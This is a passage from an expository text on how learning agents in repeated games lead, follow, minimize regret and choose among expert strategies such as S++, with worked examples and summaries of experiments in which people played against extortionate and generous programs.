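One round of punishment isn't always enough. If a deviation gains the partner 6 points and each round of punishment costs it 2, the partner is still ahead after two rounds. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, uses leaders that keep a running account of what the partner has gained by deviating. Crandall calls the balance guilt. It stays at zero while the partner plays its part. Once the partner deviates, the leader updates the balance after every round:

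new guilt = old guilt + partner's payoff − partner's target payoff.

When a deviation first raises the partner's guilt above zero, the leader adds a small extra amount to it, 0.5 points in the 5-3-1-0 game. Guilt never falls below zero, and while it is above zero the leader plays whatever limits the partner's payoff most. Suppose the target is mutual cooperation, worth 3 points to the partner, and the partner defects in rounds 2 to 4.

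| Round | Leader | Partner | Partner's payoff | Guilt after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 2.5 + 1 − 3 = 0.5 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 0.5 + 1 − 3 < 0, so 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |

By deviating, the partner earns 7 points in rounds 2 to 4 instead of 9. Cooperating in round 3 would have cleared the account at once, but the partner would still have lost a point, earning 5 over two rounds instead of 6.

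Unlike tit-for-tat, this leader goes back to cooperating without waiting for the partner to cooperate first. That helps a partner who wants to make up but doesn't know how. However, the leader does badly against a partner who always defects. The same three rounds repeat, with the defector earning 5, 1 and 1 and the leader earning 0, 1 and 1. The leader's average of 0.67 per round is below its maximin value.

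The account also leaves out any harm the leader does. If the leader defects by mistake against a tit-for-tat partner, the partner's retaliation counts as a new offence, and the two fall into the same endless feud as two tit-for-tat players.

Crandall built these leaders as options for an expert algorithm, which chooses among ready-made strategies during play. The prisoner's dilemma has four, with targets ranging from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. None targets the lopsided plan, because a partner that looks back only one round can't learn that accepting it is the best response.

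### How a follower learns

A follower that uses fictitious play counts its partner's past moves, treats the frequencies as probabilities and plays the best response to them. Its choice depends on how it groups those moves. Suppose the partner cooperated in 9 of the 10 rounds after the follower cooperated, and in 1 of the 10 rounds after it defected. A follower that lumps all 20 rounds together estimates that the partner cooperates half the time. Under that estimate, cooperating would earn 1.5 per round and defecting would earn 3, so the follower defects.

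A follower can detect that its own moves affect its partner's if it counts the partner's moves after it cooperates separately from those after it defects. It then expects an average payoff per round of 2.7 from constant cooperation, 1.4 from constant defection and 2.45 from alternating, so it cooperates. Crandall's version keeps a separate count for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Q-learning has no model of the partner. It keeps a table with one estimate, written Q, for every combination of a situation and a move. The estimate is the total payoff the agent expects if it makes that move now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rounds discounted by δ. After each round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

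new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one round can shift the estimate. For example, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, an agent might defect after a round of mutual cooperation, a move it currently values at 20. The partner cooperates, so the agent earns 5. But the partner usually retaliates, so the agent's best estimate for its new situation is only 12. The updated estimate for defecting is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 12) = 19.58. It has fallen even though the agent just earned the highest payoff in the game.

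A Q-learning agent makes some moves at random, in case it has underrated them. If its partner's rule never changes and its table distinguishes enough situations, it eventually finds a best response. This can take thousands of rounds, more than a person will play.

### When both players follow, or both lead

When two followers play each other, each treats the other's behavior as fixed, although both are changing. A follower that tries cooperation while its partner defects earns 0, so it lowers its estimate of what cooperation will earn. The two can discover that mutual cooperation is better only if both try it at about the same time, and more than once. In Littman and Stone's prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners without memory earned an average of 1.18. They would have averaged 1.15 if they had always defected except when moving at random.

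Followers with some memory don't have to end this way. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) derives the strategies that two Q-learners with a one-round memory can settle on. In the 5-3-1-0 game, they can settle on grim trigger if δ is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation. They can settle on win-stay lose-shift only if the payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection add up to less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. This game narrowly fails that condition, because 5 + 1 equals 2 × 3.

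*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, with other payoffs, two Q-learners can learn win-stay lose-shift from suitable starting estimates. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes how such cooperation can last even if the learners keep exploring.

Two leaders have a different problem, because neither adapts. Two Godfathers with the same target cooperate from the first round, but two Bullies playing Chicken both hold course forever and get 1 each. According to slides on this work from AT&T Labs-Research, Bully overpowers other strategies and loses to itself. Littman and Stone add that a player in Chicken benefits from looking incapable of learning, since the partner then has to give way. Two clever players may therefore both delay learning as long as they can, and crash in the meantime.

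### Do Q-learners play like people?

Economists have studied Q-learning closely because sellers could use similar programs to set prices. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in the same repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They used the payoffs from the Dal Bó and Fréchette experiment described earlier, with three rewards for mutual cooperation and four values of δ, and trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each of the twelve combinations. Training usually ended when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, and they then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

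| δ | Reward 32: algorithms / people | Reward 40: algorithms / people | Reward 48: algorithms / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.9 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in every combination, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The algorithms had ample training, whereas the human figures include people's first attempts. More exploration increased the algorithms' cooperation only where cooperation was already easy. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random tries per table entry from 20 to 1,000, the algorithms cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people at a δ of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. At a δ of 0.9 and a reward of 40, however, the algorithms' cooperation rate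 fell from 39% to about 20%.

People and the algorithms also used different strategies. In the four most favourable combinations, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of people's play. The algorithms often learned win-stay lose-shift, which people hardly use, or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. A player using this second rule cooperates only after both players have defected, so two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

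Kasberger and colleagues trace this odd rule to the way the two tables develop together. While both learners defect, each one's estimated value of defecting can fall below its estimated value of cooperating. If both then switch at about the same time, the reward for mutual cooperation reinforces the switch. The resulting rule would baffle a person, because the agent would defect in every round against someone who always cooperated.

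The training set-up also affects which strategies algorithms learn. When Kasberger and colleagues had groups of ten algorithms change partners between games, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. But cooperation stayed below 10% in ten of the twelve combinations. A designer therefore can't assume that a follower trained with copies of itself has learned a strategy that suits people.

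None of these algorithms played against a person. In the online experiments in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people did play against learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms imitated people, and others maximized profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they faced the profit-maximizing algorithms.

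### Strategies that fix the ratio of the payoffs

A leader with a threat makes one outcome the partner's best choice. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a leader can do something more exact. With a class of rules called zero-determinant strategies, it can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. In an extortionate version for the 5-3-1-0 game, the relation is

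agent's average − 1 = χ × (partner's average − 1).

Each player's gain is their payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and the agent's gain is always χ times the partner's. To enforce a χ of 3, the agent defects in the first round and then chooses each move using only the outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | Probability that the agent cooperates next | Change from its last move | (Agent's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) |
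|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 0 | −1 | −13 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game the agent must switch into cooperation as often as out of it, so the changes average zero. Each number in the last column is exactly 13 times the change beside it, so the last column also averages zero, which gives the relation above. The partner's choices affect how often each row occurs but can't change this average.

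A partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. The agent then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so the partner averages 21/11 points per round (about 1.91) and the agent averages 41/11 (about 3.73). If two of these extortioners meet, both start by defecting and neither ever cooperates, so each gets 1 point per round.

A generous version measures payoffs from 3 instead of 1, so with the same factor of 3 the relation becomes 3 − agent's average = 3 × (3 − partner's average). When cooperation falls short, the agent's average drops three times as far below 3 as the partner's, and if the partner always cooperates, both get 3. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, place tit-for-tat in the same family, with a factor of 1 and therefore equal payoffs. They also prove that an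 agent can enforce fewer relations when the future counts for less. Tit-for-tat guarantees equality only in an endless game without discounting, since otherwise a partner who defects first keeps a small advantage. For the extortion factor of 3, a rule with a one-round memory needs a δ of at least 9/13, or about 0.69.

### Extortion against people

The theory predicts what a partner should do to earn the most, and Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested what people do. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. They did not know how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. Each point in the 5-3-1-0 game was worth 10 cents. The strong programs used a factor of 3 and the mild ones 1.5.

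| Program | Cooperates after both cooperated | After only the program cooperated | After only the person cooperated | After both defected | Program's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 2.37 |

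The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation rose from 53% to 76% with generous programs and from 30% to 40% with extortionate ones, though the smaller rise could be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty facing a generous program.

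A person who refuses to cooperate loses less money than the extortioner does. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that when a person cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner, the person lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. The payoff relation makes this almost inevitable, because with a factor of 3 the extortioner loses about three points for every point the person gives up. With a greedier program, the person would give up even less to inflict the same loss.

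People may not have meant to punish the program. They cooperated in 81% of rounds after it cooperated and in 22% after it defected, which could simply be reciprocity. A person who reciprocates would cooperate less with an extortioner even without noticing that the split was unfair. Still, more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few for people to learn how a partly random rule works, and that people would mind unfairness less if they knew their partner was a computer. They tested both ideas using the two strong programs and 256 students in eight groups of 32. Games lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and participants either were or weren't told that they were playing a program.

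| Game | Participants knew that the partner was a program | Participants didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generosity earned more |
| 500 rounds | Extortion earned more | Generosity earned more |

In the long games with informed participants, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Participants' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

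Neither the longer game nor knowing about the program explains the difference from the first experiment by itself. Among people who didn't know that they faced a program, cooperation with the extortioner declined over the 500 rounds, so the longer game gave them more time to resist. Knowing that they faced a program wasn't enough to make people cooperate in the 60-round games. Wang and colleagues think that people expect less fairness from a machine, and informed participants did cooperate more often after the program had defected. A simpler reason may also be that holding out can't change a fixed program's strategy, though it might change a person's mind.

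Even this result gives little reason to use extortion. Over the whole game, the extortioner averaged slightly less than the 3 points it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The payoff relations imply that its partners earned about 1.65 points per round, while the generous program's partners earned about 2.75. Compared with the generous program, the extortioner earned 0.68 points more per round, but its partners earned about 1.1 less.

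Later experiments mostly tested when people themselves extort. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), whichever player finished ahead received a bonus. Extortioners then refused to soften when their partners resisted, and the partners gave in. These studies suggest that extortion depends on the incentives around the game. The evidence that a program can profit from extorting people still comes mainly from the 64 students in the long games with informed participants.

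### When can an agent lead a person?

A general result in game theory favours leading. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) explains that a patient player who meets a series of short-term partners can earn close to its leader payoff by always taking the same action, because the partners eventually expect that action and play their best response to it. But a long-term partner, unlike a short-term one, has a reason to give up points now to change the leader's behaviour later, and people sometimes resist even when they have nothing to gain.

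An agent can therefore lead a person with a sound threat only if the person has enough rounds to see the pattern and enough memory to connect a punishment with its cause. The person also has to believe that the agent won't give way, and care more about their own points than about being treated unfairly. Extortion through a partly random rule makes the pattern hard to see, and people who do see it have a reason to resent it.

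A leader that aims at a fair outcome avoids much of this trouble. Hilbe and colleagues point out that people who faced a generous program could earn the most and get an equal split by making the same choice, while people who faced an extortioner had to choose between the two. Those facing the extortioner also had to stay until the end of the session. Wang and colleagues note that a person can escape such a program only by leaving the game, which many people could do outside a laboratory.

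## Why does minimizing regret often fail to produce cooperation?

A Q-learner can find a good reply to a partner whose rule never changes, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when the partner is changing too. Regret-minimizing algorithms guarantee that, over a long game against any partner, the agent will earn about as much as it would have by always playing its best single move against the moves the partner actually made. Regret is the shortfall from that benchmark. These algorithms work very well in competitive games such as poker, but in the prisoner's dilemma they lead an agent to defect even against a partner who would have cooperated throughout.

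### How an agent keeps its regret low

Write *a*ₜ for the agent's move in round *t*, *b*ₜ for the partner's, and *u* for the agent's payoff. The most common kind of regret, external regret, is

max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ),

where both sums run over all rounds so far. Suppose an agent guesses whether its partner will show heads or tails, winning 1 point for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. The partner shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds, and the agent breaks even. Guessing heads every time would have earned 60 − 40 = 20 points, so the agent's external regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret falls to zero or below as the game gets longer, against every possible sequence of moves.

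*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents one such algorithm, Exp3, designed for players who see only their own payoffs. The agent gives each of its *K* moves a starting weight of 1, then repeats four steps.

1. It turns the weights into probabilities. Each move gets (1 − γ) × its share of the total weight, plus γ/*K*. The second part makes sure that no move goes untried.
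2. It draws a move at random with these probabilities and receives a payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It divides the payoff by the probability of the move it drew, which gives an estimate of what that move is worth. The estimate for every other move in that round is 0.
4. It multiplies the weight of the move it drew by exp(γ × estimate/*K*).

In a prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.2, for example, the agent chooses each move with a probability of 1/2 in the first round. If it defects against a cooperator, it earns 5 points, the maximum, which counts as 1. The estimated payoff is 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2, so the weight of defection rises from 1 to exp(0.2), about 1.22, and the agent will defect in the next round with a probability of 54%. The division in step 3 corrects for how seldom the agent makes some moves. If it makes a move one time in ten, it multiplies the payoff by ten each time, which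 makes up for the nine rounds in which that move's payoff counted as 0.

Auer and colleagues prove that, with a suitable γ, Exp3's expected regret over *T* rounds is at most 2.63 √(*TK* ln *K*) on the 0-to-1 scale. For two moves and payoffs of up to 5 points, this bound is about 0.15 points per round after 10,000 rounds. After 50 rounds it is 2.2 points per round, which is more than the 2 points per round that regret can reach in the prisoner's dilemma.

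### Why this suits poker

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A no-regret agent earns at least its maximin value in the long run, and a competent partner will keep it from earning more. Auer and colleagues show that Exp3 approaches this value even if the agent doesn't know the payoff table. Favours and threats are useless in such a game, because anything that helps the partner hurts the agent just as much.

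Programmers can also use regret to prepare a program for a match by having it practise against itself. When two no-regret programs play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, which gives the program a strong strategy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) cites Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player poker, as evidence that the method works on a large scale.

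### Twenty rounds against tit-for-tat

The benchmark is misleading in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. In an example from Crandall, an agent plays 20 rounds against tit-for-tat and either cooperates in every round or defects in every round. The table uses the 5-3-1-0 payoffs.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's total payoff | 20 × 3 = 60 | 5 + 19 × 1 = 24 |
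| Agent's average payoff | 3 | 1.2 |
| Partner's moves | 20 cooperations | 1 cooperation, 19 defections |
| Total for cooperating against those moves | 60 | 3 |
| Total for defecting against those moves | 100 | 24 |
| External regret per round | 2 | 0 |

The cooperator earns two and a half times as much as the defector, yet only the cooperator has regret. Its regret is measured against a benchmark of 100 points, which assumes that it could defect in every round while its partner kept responding as if it had cooperated. No agent could earn that score, because tit-for-tat would retaliate from the second round on.

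The same thing happens with any partner. Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 point more if the partner defects. Constant defection is therefore always the benchmark, and the agent's total regret is

2 × (rounds in which both cooperated) + (rounds in which only the agent cooperated).

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's regret is a count of the rounds in which it cooperated, weighted by how much it would have gained by defecting in each. Its average regret can therefore fall to zero only if it almost stops cooperating, regardless of how its partner would have responded. Liu and colleagues point out that two agents who minimize regret this way end up defecting against each other.

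Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, note that an algorithm can achieve low regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives look worse. Constant defection does the latter. In a 20-round game, it provokes tit-for-tat into defecting 19 times, and cooperating against those defections would have earned almost nothing.

Algorithms with low regret can still earn high payoffs against some partners. Crandall paired six learning algorithms with four others for 1,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithms with less regret tended to earn more against three of the four partners. The fourth partner adjusted its demands according to what it had earned, and the algorithms with more regret earned substantially more against it. In Chicken, the algorithms with less regret tended to earn more against only one of the four partners.

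### Counting the partner's reactions

An obvious repair is to ask what the best alternative would have earned if the partner had been able to react to it. Arora and colleagues call the resulting measure policy regret:

max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ(*a*)) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

Here *b*ₜ(*a*) is the move the partner would have made in round *t* if the agent had played *a* from the start. Against tit-for-tat, the benchmark is now the 60 points from constant cooperation. The cooperator's policy regret is zero, and the defector's is 60 − 24 = 36, or 1.8 per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether an agent with no policy regret must also have no external regret. In this example, the cooperator has no policy regret but the maximum external regret.

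Crandall independently arrived at nearly the same measure and called it disappointment. The main difference is that the alternatives can be whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat or a leader with a threat, as well as single moves. For a given partner and length of game, the benchmark is constant, so an agent with less disappointment always has a higher payoff. In one of Crandall's comparisons, which covered the first 1,000 rounds of ten games, Exp3 had more disappointment than the other three algorithms with each of twelve partners.

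However, an agent can't calculate its disappointment during play, because it observes only how the partner responded to what it did, not how the partner would have responded to something else. A researcher can rerun the game with another strategy if the partner is a program, but not if the partner is a person, because the person remembers the first game.

### Staying with a choice for longer

An agent can learn something about its partner's reactions by making the same move several times in a row. Arora and colleagues therefore divide the game into batches. An ordinary no-regret algorithm chooses one move for each batch and receives only the average payoff at the end. Against tit-for-tat, three rounds per batch are enough for the algorithm to learn that cooperating earns more than defecting.

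| Length of batch | Agent's previous batch | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Cooperation | 3 | 5 |
| 1 round | Defection | 0 | 1 |
| 3 rounds | Cooperation | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 rounds | Defection | 2 | 1 |

With longer batches, cooperation is better after either kind of batch, so an algorithm that minimizes regret from batch to batch learns to cooperate.

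Arora and colleagues prove that batches work against any partner who reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds, as long as each batch is longer than the partner's memory. But the guarantee improves more slowly with batches. When a game becomes 1,000 times longer, the upper bound on Exp3's average regret shrinks by a factor of about 32 without batches, while the upper bound on its average policy regret shrinks by a factor of only 10 with them.

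An earlier algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, does the same with whole strategies. It is now known as EEE, for exploration-exploitation experts. In phase *i*, the agent picks a strategy at random with probability 1/*i*, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. The first time the agent picks a strategy, it follows that strategy for one round, the second time for two rounds, and so on. Each strategy's average includes only the payoffs earned while the agent was following it.

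Suppose EEE chooses between constant cooperation and constant defection against tit-for-tat, and happens to start with defection. It earns 5 in the first round, so it keeps defecting, and its average payoff from defection falls towards 1. Occasionally it chooses at random and may try cooperation.

| Trial of cooperation | Payoffs | Average for cooperation so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 3 | 1 |
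| Third | 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 |

After the third trial, cooperation usually has the better average and the agent switches to it. But random choices become so rare that by phase 100, after nearly 5,000 rounds, the agent can expect to have tried cooperation at random only about twice, and a person would have left long before then.

A follow-up paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, offers faster versions. The agent can reduce its random choices more slowly, or follow every strategy for the same fixed number of rounds. A fixed number speeds up learning, but the guarantee then allows a permanent gap between the agent's average payoff and the best strategy's.

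In the long run, EEE does as well as the best available strategy if the partner is "flexible". A partner is flexible if the average payoff from following a strategy against it approaches the same value whatever happened earlier, no slower than a rate that doesn't depend on that history. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat is flexible towards constant cooperation and constant defection, because its reaction to an old defection ends after one round.

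Many learners aren't flexible either. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give the example of fictitious play, the follower that counts its partner's past moves. In a game where the players only need to match moves, a fictitious player that has seen 1,000 rounds of one move won't switch until it has seen more than 1,000 rounds of the other. A long enough history can therefore make any trial the agent plans too short. Crandall notes that EEE isn't flexible, so the guarantee doesn't cover two EEE agents playing each other.

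### Why no guarantee covers every partner

No algorithm can guarantee low disappointment with every possible partner. Crandall proves this with a partner that has a secret sequence of 100 moves. The partner cooperates for the first 100 rounds, then cooperates forever if the agent's moves matched the sequence exactly and defects forever if they didn't. A strategy that plays the sequence and then always defects averages close to 5 in a long game. An agent that doesn't know the sequence has about one chance in 10³⁰ of guessing it, and if it fails, it can't average more than 1 from then on. It therefore can't guarantee an average disappointment below about 4.

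Arora and colleagues give a similar proof in which only the agent's first move matters. If the agent starts with a particular move, its partner punishes it forever. External regret doesn't capture the resulting loss, because every move is equally bad during the punishment and the agent's regret is therefore zero.

People don't use secret sequences, but the same difficulty arises when a partner might be following either of two ordinary strategies, grim trigger or always cooperating. The two look identical until the agent defects. Always cooperating is the agent's best plan with a grim-trigger partner, but with an unconditional cooperator it earns 2 points per round less than the agent could get. A single defection would reveal the partner's strategy, but if it's grim trigger, the agent can average only 1 point per round afterwards. The agent's best compromise is to toss a coin at the start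 to decide whether it will ever defect, which gives an expected disappointment of 1 with either partner. Loftin and Oliehoek prove the same kind of result for two different grim-trigger partners in a coordination game.

This pair also shows that zero disappointment isn't always desirable. The agent's disappointment with the unconditional cooperator comes only from not exploiting a generous partner. A designer who cares about the partner's payoff can have the agent cooperate with both, which is best with grim trigger and fair to the cooperator.

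Loftin and Oliehoek prove that the impossibility remains even if partners forgive. They call a partner forgiving if the long-run average from repeating any given move doesn't depend on what the agent did before. In their game, each player picks one of *N* moves, and the agent earns 1 point if the two match. With ten moves, a partner who picks at random gives the agent 0.1 points per round on average.

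If the agent's algorithm eventually settles on one move, the partner can pick at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, then match only the move the agent was least likely to choose. The agent has probably settled on a different move, so it keeps getting a payoff of 0.1 when it could have had 1. If the algorithm never stops trying other moves, the partner can predict how long the agent will stay with its current move and pick at random for slightly longer than that. The agent then always switches just before the partner would have started matching it. A partner can combine the two tricks against algorithms that may do either.

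The partner in this proof must know the agent's algorithm in detail, which a person rarely would. If the algorithm may either settle or keep exploring, there may be no computer program that can make the predictions the partner needs. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learner could succeed with every forgiving partner that a program could imitate. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they expect to gain from it. That seems a better starting point for people, who have little reason to frustrate an agent that is trying to match them.

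### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues study how much an agent must assume about its partner before low regret becomes possible again. Their measure, repeated policy regret, compares the agent with the best series of strategies it could have used, given that both its strategies and its partner's can react to the full history of play. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each has an external regret of 2 points per round but a repeated policy regret of at most 2 points for the whole game, because the only profitable change would have been to defect in the last round.

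In general, an agent provably can't keep this regret low without three restrictions. First, the benchmark strategy may change only slowly, because otherwise it could be one that uses hindsight to guess the partner's every move correctly. Second, the benchmark strategy must have an imperfect memory, and third, so must the partner. Limiting the partner's memory to one round doesn't help, because a player can use its own moves as notes. For example, a partner could decide from the agent's first move whether to cooperate or defect, and then keep repeating its own last move forever.

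Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially. In a two-player game, their simplest algorithm requires the partner's probability of making a given move after one history to be at least 7/8 of its probability after any other. The partner's chance of cooperating then can't vary by more than about 7 percentage points, whatever the agent has done. This rules out tit-for-tat, whose chance of cooperating is either 0 or 100%, depending on the agent's previous move.

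Another of their algorithms allows the partner to react more sharply. The partner can follow any rule with a short memory, as long as it sometimes moves at random and changes its rule only slowly. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional mistakes would qualify. But halving the average regret can take 16 times as many rounds. Both algorithms also learn from the partner's full strategy, meaning what the partner would have done after every relevant history, while a person reveals only one move per round.

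In the experiments, pairs of programs played a Stag Hunt. Two stag hunters earned 1 each and two hare hunters 0.5 each. If only one player hunted stag, that player earned 0.1 and the other 0.8. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. In each of 10,000 runs, both programs started from random strategies and minimized a simplified version of the new measure for 100,000 steps. Liu and colleagues report that this led to joint stag hunting more often. The result is encouraging for training programs together, but it is little evidence of how well a program would do with 50 rounds to win over a hesitant person.

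### When is low regret still a sensible aim?

External regret goes wrong because it treats the partner's moves as fixed. When the partner doesn't react to the agent, external regret works well and is practically the same as disappointment. De Farias and Megiddo contrast a driver who picks a route to work with an airline that sets its fares. The driver's choice has almost no effect on tomorrow's traffic, but the airline's prices affect what its competitors charge. When an agent deals with the same person repeatedly, its choices usually affect what that person does, as the airline's prices affect its competitors.

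Low regret is compatible with cooperation in some games, even when the partner reacts. The table applies the definition to the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma and for Littman and Stone's versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

| Game | What the players keep doing | Agent's average payoff | External regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
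| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | Both swerve | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | They take turns swerving | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt hare | 1 | 0 |

A no-regret agent can't keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, or keep swerving in Chicken when the other player also swerves. It can take turns with a partner in Chicken, because alternating then earns more than always swerving or always going straight. It can also hunt stag in the stag hunt, but the no-regret guarantee doesn't ensure that it will, because an agent that hunts hare with another hare hunter also has no regret.

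The no-regret guarantee is more useful as protection, because an agent that has it can't do worse than its maximin value in the long run, even with a hostile partner. De Farias and Megiddo point out that the strategies EEE chooses from can include a regret-minimizing algorithm, which gives EEE the same protection. The agent can then cooperate with partners who respond well to it and fall back on minimizing regret with those who don't.

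## How can an agent choose among several strategies during play?

No strategy described so far suits every partner. A leader needs a partner who adapts, a follower needs one who doesn't, and simple reciprocity needs a game with an obvious cooperative move. An expert algorithm holds several strategies, called experts, and chooses among them during play. EEE compares what each expert has earned so far, which can take thousands of rounds. S++, which Crandall introduced in 2014, is faster because it estimates what each expert could earn and ignores those with poor prospects.

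### How S++ builds its experts

S++ needs to know both players' payoffs. From these it calculates a range of compromises, some fair and some lopsided. It gives the agent's payoff a weight ω between 0 and 1, gives the partner's payoff the remaining weight, and looks for the pair of moves with the highest value of

ω × agent's payoff + (1 − ω) × partner's payoff.

In the 5-3-1-0 game, weighting both players' payoffs equally gives mutual cooperation a value of 3, lone defection by either player 2.5, and mutual defection 1, so S++ picks mutual cooperation. If ω, the weight on the agent's own payoff, is 0.9, the value of the agent defecting alone rises to 4.5, and S++ picks that outcome instead. If ω is 0.1, S++ picks the outcome where the partner defects alone. S++ then adds compromises that alternate between two of these outcomes from round to round.

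| Compromise | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent defects | 5 | 0 |
| Alternate between mutual cooperation and the agent defecting alone | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Take turns defecting alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alternate between mutual cooperation and the partner defecting alone | 1.5 | 4 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 5 |

The second row is the lopsided plan from earlier sections. S++ leaves out longer cycles because a partner would have trouble recognizing them. The method also works when each round consists of several moves, as in the Block Game, because combining the two payoffs into one sum turns the game into an ordinary planning problem.

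In the version that Crandall and colleagues tested with people, S++ keeps five compromises. One is the closest to the egalitarian solution. Two others are each the best for one player among those that give the other at least the maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma, these three are mutual cooperation and the two compromises that give one player 4 and the other 1.5. S++ chooses the remaining two so that the five differ as much as possible.

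Each compromise becomes two experts, a trigger strategy and an unconditional follower. The trigger strategy is a leader that tracks the partner's gains, as described earlier. The follower plays the agent's half of the compromise and never punishes. For mutual cooperation, the trigger strategy is a form of generous tit-for-tat, and the follower always cooperates.

S++ has three more experts, for a total of 13. One plays the maximin strategy, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting in every round. Another learns a model of how the partner reacts and works out the best response. Crandall and colleagues call the third a preventative strategy. The full set therefore includes leaders for partners who adapt, followers for partners who insist on something, and a defence against hostile partners.

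### Which experts are worth considering?

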